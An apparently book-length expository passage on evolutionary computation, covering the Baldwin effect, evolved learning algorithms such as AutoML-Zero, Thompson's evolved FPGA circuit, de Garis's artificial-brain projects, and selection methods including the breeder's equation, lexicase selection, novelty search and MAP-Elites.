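Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. It looks like the inheritance of acquired traits, the idea associated with Lamarck, but learned settings never enter the genes. An organism that learned to close its seventh switch still passes on "undecided" at that position. Another organism, which has "present" there through mutation or recombination, learns faster and so leaves more offspring. Learning gives value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless (Houghton, 2024, *Cooperation as well as learning*).

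Hinton and Nowlan add that Lamarckian inheritance would be hard to compute even if biology allowed it. The body would have to run development backwards to find the genetic changes that would produce the learned wiring. Shuvaev and colleagues do something close to this when they fit the genomic network to trained weights, and they acknowledge that this step is Lamarckian. A programmer can use either method.

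Learning helps in this model only if the organism can recognise the good network when it finds it, which requires some signal of success. The Baldwin effect also matters only where the landscape would be hard to search without learning, and Hinton and Nowlan left open whether natural landscapes are like that. *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* points out that their organisms learn by random search, a very weak method. Better learning should strengthen the effect, since an organism could then solve problems with more undecided positions.

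### Evolving the learning algorithm itself

The outer loop can also search for a network's learning rule. Around 1990 the philosopher David Chalmers wrote such a rule as a formula, stored its coefficients as a string of binary digits and evolved the string. This produced the delta rule, a known method for training simple networks. In 1994 Samy Bengio and colleagues evolved a rule made of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions for a network of four neurons.

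Both of these searches started with a network that people had designed, whereas *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) started with empty programs. Each program has three parts. Setup prepares the memory, Predict turns an input into an answer, and Learn changes the memory once the correct answer is available. The programs can use 65 operations that students meet before calculus, such as adding numbers, multiplying matrices and drawing random values, and none of these operations computes a gradient.

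To score a program, the computer runs Predict and Learn on a series of examples and then tests Predict alone on new ones. All programs start empty. At each step, the search copies the highest-scoring of ten randomly chosen programs. It usually changes the copy by adding or removing an instruction, rewriting one of the three parts at random, or altering a single argument. The copy then replaces the oldest program in the population.

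Good programs are extremely rare in this space. Real and colleagues first measured how rare, using the simple task of predicting a number as a weighted sum of eight inputs. Even when they allowed only the operations that a known solution needs and fixed the programs at the right length, only one random program in 10 million beat the standard method. For some equally trivial tasks, the figure was one in 10¹², or 40 bits in Kimura's measure. Evolution was five times as efficient as random sampling on the weighted sum. In a blog post about the work, Real and Liang (2020) wrote that evolution could be tens of thousands of times faster in such sparse spaces.

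The next test used data from small neural networks with random weights. When the search scored programs on a single task, evolution produced a program with the network's structure and the correct weights already written in, so it had nothing left to learn. When the search scored programs on many tasks, up to 100, no fixed set of weights could solve them all. Programs that could learn therefore scored higher, and evolution produced code that learns the weights by backpropagation.

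But Real and colleagues had greatly narrowed this search. They fixed the length of the Learn part and let it use only the eight operations that appear in gradient training of a two-layer network. They then removed these restrictions, allowed 58 operations in Predict and Learn, and scored programs on how well they told apart pairs of image categories, such as cats and trucks. They reported in a competition entry that a single experiment evaluated a trillion algorithms.

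In 13 of 20 experiments, the best program beat an ordinary two-layer network on pairs of categories that were new to it. On the final test, the best program scored 84.1%, the two-layer network 82.2% and a linear method 77.7%. The search rediscovered several techniques that researchers use, including adding noise to the inputs, rescaling the gradient to a fixed length and combining the weights from many training steps. Removing the weight combination lowered the program's accuracy by 4.1 points, more than removing any other technique.

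The techniques that evolved depended on the training conditions. When each program could train on only 80 examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved noise inside the network, compared with none of 30 when programs could train on 800. When training was short, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrinks over time, compared with 3 of 30 when training was long.

Everything useful in these programs was already known, and Real and Liang wrote that they had "yet to evolve fundamentally new algorithms". The instruction set has no loops, so the code for each layer of a network has to evolve separately. People also had to inspect the evolved code. For example, a program might compute its learning rate from a quantity that happened to be the right size on the training tasks, then fail on larger images until someone replaced that quantity with an adjustable number.

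The trillion evaluations were feasible because each one trained a tiny model on simplified images. At Cotra's 10²⁴ FLOP per simulated life, a trillion evaluations would take 10³⁶ FLOP, two billion times the computation used to train Grok 4. An outer loop searching for learning algorithms as rare as these can't test them at full size, so it has to rely on small tests whose results may not carry over.

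### Evolved learners since 2020

Later searches have mostly started from methods designed by people. In 2021 John Co-Reyes and colleagues evolved the error measure that a reinforcement-learning program tries to reduce. In 2023 Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google evolved Lion, a rule for turning gradients into weight changes, from a population that began with AdamW, the usual rule. Lion keeps a running average of past gradients and uses only the sign of each entry, so it needs less memory than AdamW. In both cases, backpropagation computed the gradients and evolution searched for a way to use them.

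*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) returns to combining innate wiring with learning, using small networks that grow from a compact genome and then adjust their connections as they run. Evolution found suitable settings for the learning rule on each task, but wiring influenced performance more than learning did. The grown networks had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired ones. This figure rests on only 65 competent random networks, and the study has no comparison with other compact encodings such as HyperNEAT.

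*Learning Time-Varying Connectomes for Stable Behavior Across Development* (2026) extends HyperNEAT by giving the evolved generator the network's age as an extra input, so one small genotype can produce the wiring for every stage of development. None of these searches has produced a replacement for backpropagation.

### Whether pretraining stands in for evolution

Pretraining, the general training on text that a language model gets before any fine-tuning, may do for the model what evolution did for a newborn. Zador made the related argument in 2019 that an artificial network starting from random weights has to acquire both what an animal inherits and what it learns. Zador therefore suggested that "supervised evolution" would be as accurate a name as "supervised learning" (training on examples with known answers), and added that artificial evolution may be much faster than natural evolution.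 This fits the gap between Grok 4's training run and Cotra's evolution anchor.

In *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence*, Hannun (2021) thinks that most of the computation behind human intelligence took place in evolution, which ran for nearly four billion years, about 10⁹ times as long as a person learns. Hannun also thinks that AI research invests too little in the outer loop, the process that produces the learner, even after allowing for how wasteful evolution is. Evolution produced an ability to learn, and Hannun doubts that people can design something so complex by hand. AI does have an outer loop of a kind, since researchers keep the architectures and training methods that work and drop the others.

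Hannun's comparison of running times overstates what evolution contributed. Everything a newborn inherits through DNA fits into 750 megabytes, and by Kimura's estimate, what selection has added since the Cambrian would fit into about 12 megabytes. GPT-2 is a small model by current standards, but its weights, at 16 bits each, take up four times as much space as the human genome. A short description can still be very hard to find, as the one-in-10¹² programs show.

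The same figures are evidence against treating pretraining as a copy of evolution. Pretraining writes knowledge directly into the weights, as learning does in a brain, and has no bottleneck that forces it to find compact rules. Zador makes a similar point about reusing trained networks, which passes all their connections to the next task. He expects that passing connections through a genome selects for more general rules. Experiments by Shuvaev and colleagues only partly support this, because their compressed networks did not learn their original task any faster.

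Language models are strong evidence that pretraining can replace much of what evolution supplied. In 2019 Zador wrote that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense, and predicted that only a machine structured much like a brain would match human abilities. Language models, whose architecture people designed, have since far surpassed a four-year-old in language and reasoning. They learned from text that people wrote, so they are weaker evidence about Zador's physical examples, such as building a nest or stalking prey.

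Hannun's argument is harder to test, because it concerns how well a system learns after training. Language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in their instructions, although their designers trained them only to predict text. Similarly, in AutoML-Zero, a learner appeared once the tasks became too varied to memorise. But in the 2025 test by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, which people do every day. Newer models may do better. A fair test would measure how much experience a model needs to learn something its training data didn't cover, and compare that with how much a person needs. Good performance on familiar work doesn't show how well a system learns, because a large store of knowledge is enough to produce it.

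## Evolving circuits and other hardware

Apart from the jointed plate that Rechenberg's group tested in a wind tunnel, every engineered candidate described so far has been a program or a simulated network. A candidate can also be a physical object, such as a circuit or a robot. Physics then determines its behavior in full detail, so the experimenter doesn't have to simulate the object or its environment. The computation needed to simulate an environment made the estimates for repeating biological evolution so uncertain. Physical tests also have drawbacks, because they run in real time, give a slightly different score each time, and can wear out the object.

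A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuit depends on the contents of a memory. Writing new bits to the memory produces a new circuit almost at once, without the work or wear of building each candidate. Some types can be rewritten an unlimited number of times.

### A chip that tells two tones apart

In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex became the first to evolve an FPGA's configuration by testing every candidate on the chip itself. As Thompson (1997) describes in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, the circuit had to distinguish square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, outputting a steady 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer could do this easily with a clock or a few external timing components, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell of the chip reacts within five nanoseconds, so the circuit had to measure periods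 roughly 100,000 times longer than a cell's delay.

Thompson used a corner of the chip with 10 × 10 cells, each wired to its neighbours. Eighteen bits per cell set what it computes and where it sends signals, so the genotype had 1,800 binary digits. Every such string is a valid circuit, and none can damage the chip. The search worked as follows:

1. Start with 50 random strings.
2. For each string, reset the chip, load the string and play ten half-second tones, five of each kind in random order.
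3. Score the circuit by how much its average output voltage differs between the two tones. Either tone may have the higher voltage.
4. Copy the best string unchanged into the next generation. Fill the other 49 places with offspring, giving the best string about twice as many as the median one. Use crossover 70% of the time and flip 2.7 digits per string on average.

An earlier version of the score checked only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a digital 0 and 1, and the search failed because small improvements did not raise the score. Thompson also had to adjust the score so that a circuit that only copied its input got zero. Without this change, small measurement effects raised the scores of these useless circuits, and the search got stuck on them.

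No circuit in the first generation could do any part of the task. After 220 generations, the best one was basically copying its input. By generation 1,100, it produced a nearly steady 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone but still copied the other tone. Strange waveforms then replaced this output, mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other. By generation 2,800, the outputs had swapped, giving 0 volts for 1 kHz. The last occasional errors disappeared around generation 4,100, and Thompson stopped at 5,000.

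That makes 250,000 evaluations of five seconds each, or 14.5 days of testing. The 1,800 digits allow about 10⁵⁴² configurations, so the search tried almost none of them.

### Cells that matter without a connection

Thompson then worked out which cells the circuit needed. A program fixed one cell after another to a constant output and left it that way if the score didn't fall. The circuit needed only 32 of the 100 cells. Some of these had no wired path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse, in one case severely. Thompson suggested that they acted through the shared power supply or through electromagnetic coupling. Later tests showed that these cells lie next to the paths of timing-critical signals and probably alter their delays.

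Those tests also found that the circuit is inactive while the input is high, but within 200 nanoseconds after the input drops, the output is correct for the pulse's length. Neither a software simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate small chips worked. The best guess was that some unintended capacitance in the chip slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. A search that tested candidates in that simulator would have rejected this circuit.

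Engineers exclude such effects on purpose. They divide a system into parts and restrict how the parts interact, because nobody can solve the equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. Digital designers also treat transistors as simple switches and use a clock to control feedback. Thompson's search scored circuits only on their output, so it kept any physical effect that helped. He thought the circuit used much less silicon than a human design would, but admitted that a "genius" designer might prove him wrong.

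The effects can even come from outside the circuit. Jon Bird and Paul Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator and got a radio receiver, which could output an oscillation without generating it.

### What the savings cost

A circuit that depends on unintended effects is hard to move to new conditions. During evolution the chip was at 31°C, give or take 5°C, and the final circuit worked perfectly within that range. Thompson then heated the chip to 43°C with a 60-watt bulb, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. At both temperatures, the output for one of the tones began to flicker.

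Thompson also loaded the final population into a different corner of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7% of its fitness there, but another member of the population was within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, which took about seven hours, performance was perfect again. The circuit also performed worse on another chip of the same model.

Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips could run in parallel, so testing would take no longer. Selection would then favour circuits that work under all these conditions, though he wasn't certain the approach would succeed. It would presumably remove some of the savings, because a circuit could no longer use effects found in only one chip. Software has an advantage here because an engineer can copy a trained network's weights to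 thousands of chips without retraining it for each one.

### De Garis's artificial brain

In 1993 Hugo de Garis, a researcher at the ATR laboratories in Japan, set out to use evolvable chips to build an artificial brain with a billion neurons by 2001. A few years later, in *ATR's BILLION NEURON ARTIFICIAL BRAIN PROJECT*, he still expected to finish on time and predicted a trillion-dollar industry within 20 years.

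The plan was to evolve thousands of small networks, called modules, one at a time. People would choose each module's function and decide how to connect the modules. A special computer, the CAM-Brain Machine, would evolve them using 72 FPGAs. A genotype of about 100,000 digits specified where neurons would grow connections inside a cube of 24 × 24 × 24 cells, and the machine compared the resulting network's output with a target. Unlike Thompson's circuit, these networks were purely digital, so the results didn't depend on the physics of a particular chip.

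Evolving a module took up to 60,000 evaluations, or up to 69 minutes on an earlier machine. De Garis, Korkin and Shimohara (2000), in *ATR's "CAM-Brain Machine" (CBM) and Artificial Brains*, put the new machine's time at about one second. That seems optimistic, because their figure of 829 billion cell updates per module would take about six seconds at the finished machine's 130 billion updates per second. Even at that speed, the new machine was about 650 times faster than the earlier one.

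By then the planned size had fallen from a billion neurons to 75 million, in 64,000 modules. These were to control a robot kitten, which de Garis and Korkin expected to be running around the laboratory in about two years (*An artificial brain*, 2001). The modules that the group had evolved in software tests were modest, and included a timer that outputs 30 zeros, 20 ones and 20 zeros, and a detector for moving lines. When a module was evolved to output a long, irregular curve, it followed the curve only for a limited time. De Garis called this limit a module's evolvable capacity, and studied it in a new model in *Evolvability limits* (de Garis, 2002).

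Fast evaluation also made people the bottleneck. De Garis and Korkin assumed that an engineer would need 30 minutes to choose a module's function and write its fitness measure. For 64,000 modules that is 32,000 hours, which they allotted to a team of 16 over two years. They didn't plan to select on the performance of the whole brain, so its intelligence would have depended on the people who connected the modules.

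Nobody finished the brain. *Initial Evolution Results on CAM-Brain Machines (CBMs)* (de Garis, Buller and colleagues, 2001) reports the first experiments on the real machines, which still tested whether single modules evolved well enough. Starlab, a research company in Brussels, employed de Garis and bought a half-million-dollar machine. In his account, which Broderick (2002) reposted in *the exciting and dismal life of Hugo de Garis*, Starlab didn't pay the full price, and the machine's designer switched it off over the internet. De Garis had seen it running for only about a month. Starlab went bankrupt in 2001. Of the four machines, he thought that the three in Japan and Europe were probably sitting unused, and that the designer still had the fourth and was perhaps playing with it. Xilinx had also stopped making the chips the machines used.

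De Garis tried again at Xiamen University in China, with a four-year budget of 10.5 million yuan from 2008. In *The China-Brain Project*, De Garis, Zhou and colleagues planned 10,000 to 50,000 modules to control a humanoid robot. After six months they had evolved face detectors and a shoe detector that rejected faces about 95% of the time. They had also decided to program the robot's movements with its manufacturer's software instead of evolving them. De Garis retired in late 2010, before the project was due to end.

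The first project ended for lack of money, so it was not a fair test of the idea. But even with more money, the modules would have had the same limited capacity, and people would still have had to write tens of thousands of fitness functions.

### Robots that evolved before anyone built them

In *Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms*, Lipson and Pollack (2000) evolved robots in simulation and built only a few of the winners. The robots were made of bars, motors that change a bar's length, and artificial neurons that control the motors. The search started with 200 empty robots. Mutations added, removed and altered parts, and fitness was the distance a robot moved in a fixed time. After 300 to 600 generations, or about 100,000 simulated evaluations, a 3D printer made three of the robots in plastic, and people only had to snap in the motors.

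Each robot took 12 to 22 hours to print. At the average of about 17 hours, printing all 100,000 candidates on one machine would have taken nearly 200 years. The simulated search took several days, according to HPCwire's *SCIENCE & ENGINEERING NEWS* (2000).

However, the simulator modeled friction unrealistically, and the limbs of two robots slipped on the real floor. The distances below are adjusted for the printed robots' smaller size.

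| Robot | Distance in simulation (cm) | Distance in reality (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 38.4 |
| Arrow | 59.6 | 22.5 |
| Pusher | 85.1 | 23.4 |

Of the three robots, the slowest in simulation was the fastest in reality. That is too few robots to prove much, but one would expect this when a simulator has errors. Selection favours candidates that benefit from the errors, just as it favoured the unintended effects in Thompson's chip. Thompson's circuit worked because those effects were real.

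### Evaluations per day

A physical test that lasts one second allows 86,400 evaluations per day on one test rig, if loading and resetting take no time. The speed of a simulated test depends on how much computation it needs. A world as detailed as Minecraft takes about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, so an Nvidia H100 chip, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, could at best run 2,000 such worlds at once in real time.

| Test | Evaluations per day |
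|---|---|
| Thompson's chip, 5 seconds per test | 17,000 |
| Any physical test of 1 second | 86,400 |
| De Garis's older machine | 1.3 million |
| 1 second in a Minecraft-like world, one H100 | 170 million |
| CAM-Brain Machine at its stated speed | 800 million |

The Minecraft figure doesn't include the computation needed to run the candidate's brain. A brain that needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would use the chip's entire capacity, and the simulation would run no faster than a physical test. For candidates of that size, replacing the simulated world with the real one saves almost no computation. Physical evaluation saves a lot of computation only if the brain is a physical device that does its own computing, like Thompson's circuit.

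Testing hardware in real time becomes a bigger obstacle as tests get longer. In MacKay's model, a population takes about 1,100 generations to acquire the 280,000 bits that may separate humans from their ape ancestors. If each candidate has to grow up for 32 years before its test, those generations take about 35,000 years. More test rigs would allow a larger population but wouldn't shorten a generation, whereas a simulated childhood can run faster on faster computers.

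### Work since 2025

Recent evolutionary work on hardware often searches in software before anyone builds anything, as Lipson and Pollack did. *Joint Hardware-Workload Co-Optimization for In-Memory Computing Accelerators* (2026) uses a genetic algorithm to design chips that do arithmetic inside their memory. Most of the design choices, such as the number of rows in a memory array, are discrete, so there is no gradient to follow. The genetic algorithm was chosen over five alternatives, including evolution strategies, in a comparison on a smaller version of the problem. *VPR-Evolve* (2026) evolves the program that lays out circuits on FPGAs and also evaluates each candidate in software.

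Interest in physical computing has grown because of the energy conventional AI chips use. The survey *Beyond Silicon* (2026) covers neural networks made from light circuits, chemical reactions and living nerve tissue, and finds few principled ways to compare them. Programs that search for network designs often save time by scoring candidates without training them, but this is risky for physical devices because they are imperfect. *LLM-Guided Neural Architecture Search for Robust Co-Design of Physical Neural Networks* (2026) found that once hardware imperfections were included, these scores correlated negatively with accuracy, so picking the high scorers was worse than picking at random. Its evolutionary search therefore trains every candidate in full, with noise.

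Other researchers are developing materials that change their own structure. *Hardware Implementation of Tunable Fractional-Order Capacitors by Morphogenesis of Conducting Polymer Dendrites* (2025) describes branching polymer threads grown between electrodes. Low voltages read the device, and higher ones make the threads grow, which changes how they carry signals. The paper suggests that an array of such electrodes could become a "hardware playground for evolutionary computation". *Sprouting Fields of Conducting Polymer Dendrites as Evolving Organic Electrochemical Frameworks* (2026) continues this line of work. In a search on such a device, each candidate would grow on top of what earlier ones had left behind, a problem Thompson avoided by resetting his chip.

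Researchers have also designed search algorithms to run on neuromorphic chips, which imitate how nerve cells signal. According to *Neuromorphic-based metaheuristics* (2025), only a few of these algorithms have run on real devices, and some problems need more numerical precision than the devices offer.

*Self-Organising Digital Circuits* (2026) uses gradients to train a single neural network that adjusts the gates of many different circuits. It argues that evolutionary search, by contrast, has to start over for every circuit and needs longer genotypes as circuits grow. The network repaired more than 99.99% of errors, even when the damage was five times as large as in training, and it also worked on circuits 1.7 times as wide as those it had trained on. The method treats gates as ideal digital components, so it could not have found a circuit like Thompson's.

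## Targeting selection

Every evaluation takes time or computation, whether the candidate is a chip, a robot or a program, so the experimenter wants as much progress from each one as possible. Breeders have the same problem because they must feed every cow they measure. They use a short formula to predict how much one round of selection will change a population, and it also applies to evolutionary algorithms.

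### The breeder's equation

Suppose a breeder measures a trait, keeps the animals with the highest scores and mates them at random. The average of the next generation should then rise by

R = i × h² × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The selection intensity, i, is the number of standard deviations by which the chosen parents' average score exceeds the population's. The heritability, h², is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences parents pass on to their offspring. Most of the rest comes from luck, upbringing and measurement error. The textbook chapter *Short-term Changes in the Mean* explains that the prediction works best when many genes each have a small effect.

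If the scores follow a normal distribution, i depends only on the share of the population that the breeder keeps. The second column of the table comes from Walsh's *Short-Term Selection Response* (2023). The other columns apply its values to candidates whose true abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points, first with exact scores and then with a random error of 20 points in each score.

| Share kept | Selection intensity | Gain with exact scores | Gain with noisy scores |
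|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 17.5 | 7.8 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 26.7 | 11.9 |

Keeping one candidate in 100 instead of one in two only about triples the gain. The noise raises the variance of the scores from 100 to 500, so the heritability falls from 1 to 0.2. The gain falls by a smaller factor, 2.2, because the noise also raises the standard deviation of the scores from 10 points to 22.4.

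The same formula shows why survival is a slow way to select for one ability. In its more general form, the gain is the product of the selection intensity, the standard deviation of the heritable differences, and the accuracy, which is the correlation between a candidate's score and what it can pass on. If survival has an accuracy of 0.05 for reasoning ability and a direct test has an accuracy of 0.7, the direct test raises reasoning ability 14 times as fast at the same intensity.

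An experimenter can also improve accuracy by testing each candidate several times, but this leaves fewer candidates to choose from. *Short-term Changes in the Mean* gives the example of a breeder who can make 500 measurements and needs 50 parents. Measuring 500 animals once means keeping the best 10%, while measuring 100 animals five times means keeping half, which cuts the selection intensity from 1.75 to 0.80. By the chapter's formula, repeated measurement produces more improvement only if less than 1% of the variance in a single score reflects lasting differences between animals. With 5,000 measurements and the same 50 parents, it produces more improvement whenever that share is below about half. An experimenter who can make few measurements should therefore usually test more candidates, and repeat the tests when many more measurements are possible.

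Some noise can be removed without extra testing. In 1961 Charles Gardner was selecting maize plants for yield, but differences in soil and other conditions hid most of the genetic differences. He divided the field into blocks and kept the best plants in each, which raised yields by about 4% a year. Giving every candidate in a generation the same test questions similarly reduces noise in an evolutionary algorithm.

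### What strong selection uses up

The equation predicts the gain from one generation of selection. Robertson (1960), in *A theory of limits in artificial selection*, calculated the total gain if selection continues until no useful variation remains. If N parents produce each generation, chance alone removes about 1/(2N) of the genetic variance per generation, because some gene variants leave no copies, so the gain per generation shrinks in proportion. The total gain is 2N times the gain in the first generation, and the population reaches half of it in about 1.4N generations.

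Strong selection makes the first gain larger but N smaller. The table shows the result when a breeder measures 1,000 animals per generation, with gains in units of h²σ:

| Parents kept | Gain in the first generation | Total gain | Generations to reach half the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.80 | 800 | 700 |
| 100 | 1.75 | 350 | 140 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 53 | 14 |

On these figures, keeping 10 parents is best for about the first 20 generations. Keeping 100 is then best until about generation 520, and keeping 500 is best after that. Robertson found that the total gain is always highest when the breeder keeps half.

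The calculation leaves out new mutations and assumes that selection on each gene is weak. In a large population, selection fixes nearly all the good variants, so the share kept matters less to the final result. In Robertson's example, it made little difference even with 50 animals measured per generation. The theory has also done fairly well in practice. *Can quantitative and population genetics help us understand evolutionary computation?* compares it with selection experiments on maize, mice and fruit flies, where the gains over 50 generations were 10% to 20% below the prediction.

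According to that paper, the best way to use a fixed number of evaluations is also to keep the best 27% of candidates in each generation, if scores are exact and the population size stays constant. With 10,000 evaluations, the best plan is about 121 candidates per generation for 82 generations, which gains about 57 times the initial standard deviation. Shrinking the population as the evaluations run out does somewhat better.

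### Earlier and cheaper tests

Progress per year is the gain per generation divided by the length of a generation in years. Walsh points out that breeders who wait longer can judge an animal more accurately, but each generation then takes longer. Suppose a simulated child takes 32 years to grow up, and a test at age eight is half as accurate as a perfect test at 32. Selecting at eight gives half the gain in a quarter of the time, so progress is twice as fast.

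A short test can also screen candidates before a full one. Suppose the full test is exact but takes as much computation as 100 short tests, and the two tests have a correlation of 0.5. An experimenter who needs ten parents and has enough computation for 200 full tests could run them all on random candidates and keep the best 5%, which would average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean. If the experimenter instead used half the computation to give 10,000 candidates the short test, then gave the best 100 the full test and kept the best ten, the parents would average about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean.

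Selection can also use predictions, which take less work than full tests. Bulls give no milk, so dairy breeders choose bulls whose sisters give a lot. According to *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, selecting on the record of one full sibling gives half the gain of selecting on an animal's own record. In an evolutionary algorithm, the experimenter can train a model on past evaluations to predict the scores of untested candidates. *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017) uses such a model to reduce the number of real evaluations.

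Selecting on predictions has two drawbacks. A model that was accurate for ordinary candidates may be wrong about the unusual ones that selection favours, so the experimenter has to keep testing some of them in full and retraining the model. In the physical neural networks described earlier, the proxy scores were negatively correlated with accuracy, so selecting on them makes the population less accurate. The second drawback is a loss of diversity. Robertson showed that using relatives' records speeds up early progress but always reduces the final gain. A learned predictor that gives similar candidates similar scores could have the same effect, because selection would keep many near-copies.

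A different problem with difficult tests is that most candidates get the same score. If every candidate fails, σ is zero and so is the gain, however strong the selection. If one candidate in 10,000 can pass, a generation of 100 has about a 1% chance of including one that can. A common remedy is to start with a task that some of the population can already do, then raise the difficulty as the population improves. The Avida experiment did something similar by rewarding simpler functions.

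Graded tasks work only if the experimenter knows which easy tasks lead to the hard one. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call this approach difficult and ad hoc, because the experimenter has to identify the intermediate steps in advance and decide when to switch from one to the next. They write that this may be impossible for ambitious goals.

### Separate cases instead of a total

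A test usually has many cases, and adding up the results hides which ones a candidate can do. Lexicase selection, which Lee Spector proposed in 2012 for evolving programs, uses the cases separately. To choose one parent, the algorithm puts the cases in random order and starts with the whole population. It keeps only the candidates with the best result on the first case, then only the best of those on the second, and so on until one candidate remains or the cases run out. If several candidates remain at the end, it picks one at random. It shuffles the cases again for the next parent.

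Suppose three candidates take four tests:

| Candidate | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | pass | pass | fail | 3 |
| B | pass | pass | fail | fail | 2 |
| C | fail | fail | fail | pass | 1 |

Selecting the two candidates with the highest totals keeps A and B and loses C, the only one that passes case 4. Lexicase selection makes C the parent whenever case 4 comes first, which is a quarter of the time. Otherwise it selects A, and never B, because A passes every case that B passes. The population therefore keeps the abilities that a later recombination would need to pass all four cases.

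Thomas Helmuth, Spector and colleagues found that lexicase selection solved more program-writing problems than selection on total scores. Lexicase selection needs no extra evaluations, but it is sensitive to noise, since one lucky result on the first case can determine which candidate becomes a parent. When the results are numbers instead of passes and failures, a tiny difference can also determine the parent, so later versions count nearly equal results as ties.

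Lexicase selection seems well suited to a broad test such as the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, which divides cognition into ten areas. Selection on the average score would favour candidates that are decent in most areas, while lexicase selection would also keep a candidate that is poor in nine areas but the best at long-term memory. It does not help in an area where every candidate scores zero.

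### Rewarding new behaviour

Lehman and Stanley go further and drop the goal from selection. They think a score measuring progress toward an ambitious goal will often be deceptive, rewarding steps that lead away from the solution. Stanley came to this view through Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures by repeatedly choosing the one they found most interesting. According to Quanta Magazine's *Computers Evolve a New Path Toward Human Intelligence*, he was evolving an alien face in 2007 when its eyes moved down and began to look like wheels, and he turned it into a sports car. Nearly all the interesting pictures on the site had ancestors that looked completely different.

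Someone trying to evolve the picture of a car would have discarded the alien face it descended from. In slides for a Santa Fe Institute workshop, Stanley described an attempt to re-evolve a picture of a skull by selecting images for their closeness to it. After 30,000 generations, the best results were typically terrible. He concluded that a better measure of closeness would have made things worse, because the skull's ancestors did not look like a skull.

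Lehman and Stanley's method, novelty search, works as follows:

1. Choose a description of behaviour, such as the place where a robot ends up.
2. For each new candidate, find the k candidates with the most similar behaviour, both in the current population and in an archive of past ones. The average distance to them is the candidate's novelty.
3. Select the candidates with the highest novelty as parents.
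4. If a candidate's novelty is above a threshold, add it to the archive, so that the search does not return to the same behaviour.

With a two-legged robot, this at first rewards new ways of falling over. Once all the simple falls are in the archive, the only way to do something new is to stay upright for longer.

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots in a maze. Each robot had sensors for nearby walls and for the direction of the goal, and NEAT evolved its neural network. They compared selecting robots for ending close to the goal, for novelty (ending where no other robot had), and at random. The harder of their two mazes had dead ends close to the goal, so a robot had to pass through areas with much lower fitness to reach the goal.

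| Selection | Easier maze, runs solved | Harder maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Random | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

In the easier maze, novelty search took 18,000 evaluations on average, while selecting for closeness to the goal took 56,000. In the harder maze, novelty search took about 35,000 evaluations when it succeeded, and selecting for closeness was no better than selecting at random.

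Novelty search worked because the maze limited what a robot could do. Many different networks drive their robots into the same wall and end in the same place, so few behaviours are possible until robots learn to get past obstacles. When Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls, robots could end somewhere new by wandering into the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, and selection for closeness to the goal in 2 of 100.

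Novelty search also depends on how behaviour is described, but less on how precise the description is. Dividing the maze into a grid of 16 squares, and treating all robots that ended in the same square as identical, made the search about three times slower but still effective. When the description was only the robot's distance from the goal, novelty search solved the maze in 11 of 40 runs. Robots at opposite ends of the maze can be equally far from the goal, so distance alone doesn't show which robots are on the route around the dead ends.

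Ignoring the goal is therefore a good idea when the score is deceptive, the task limits the possible behaviours, and the description distinguishes the behaviours that lead towards a solution. When the score is a reliable guide, as on OneMax, it is better to follow it. Even the simplest evolutionary algorithm finds the OneMax target quickly, but a novelty search that treated every string of 1,000 binary digits as a different behaviour would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ behaviours to explore. Few problems are that extreme, and methods that combine novelty with a score are often more practical.

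### An archive of different solutions

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced one such combination, MAP-Elites. The experimenter chooses a few features of behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell stores the best candidate found so far whose feature values fall in that cell, called an elite. The algorithm repeatedly picks an elite at random, makes a changed copy, and measures the copy's features and score. The copy takes the matching cell if the cell is empty or if the copy scores higher than the current elite.

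Competition within a cell, however strong, does not reduce the variety between cells, which avoids much of the loss that Robertson described. A mediocre candidate survives if it is the best in its cell, and its descendants may improve in a different cell.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Antoine Cully and colleagues used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for damage. The six features were the fractions of time that each foot touched the ground, and the score was walking speed. With five levels per foot, such a grid has 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. The search ran in simulation. After an injury, the real robot took under two minutes to find a stored gait that still worked. The researchers expected the cell for walking without any foot touching the ground to stay empty, but the search filled it with a gait in which the robot flipped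 onto its back and walked on its elbows.

A single best gait would have been less useful to an injured robot, but filling so many cells takes many evaluations. *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* (Vassiliades and Mouret, 2018) proposes a version of MAP-Elites that needs fewer evaluations. The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of features, so ten features with five levels each would give almost ten million cells.

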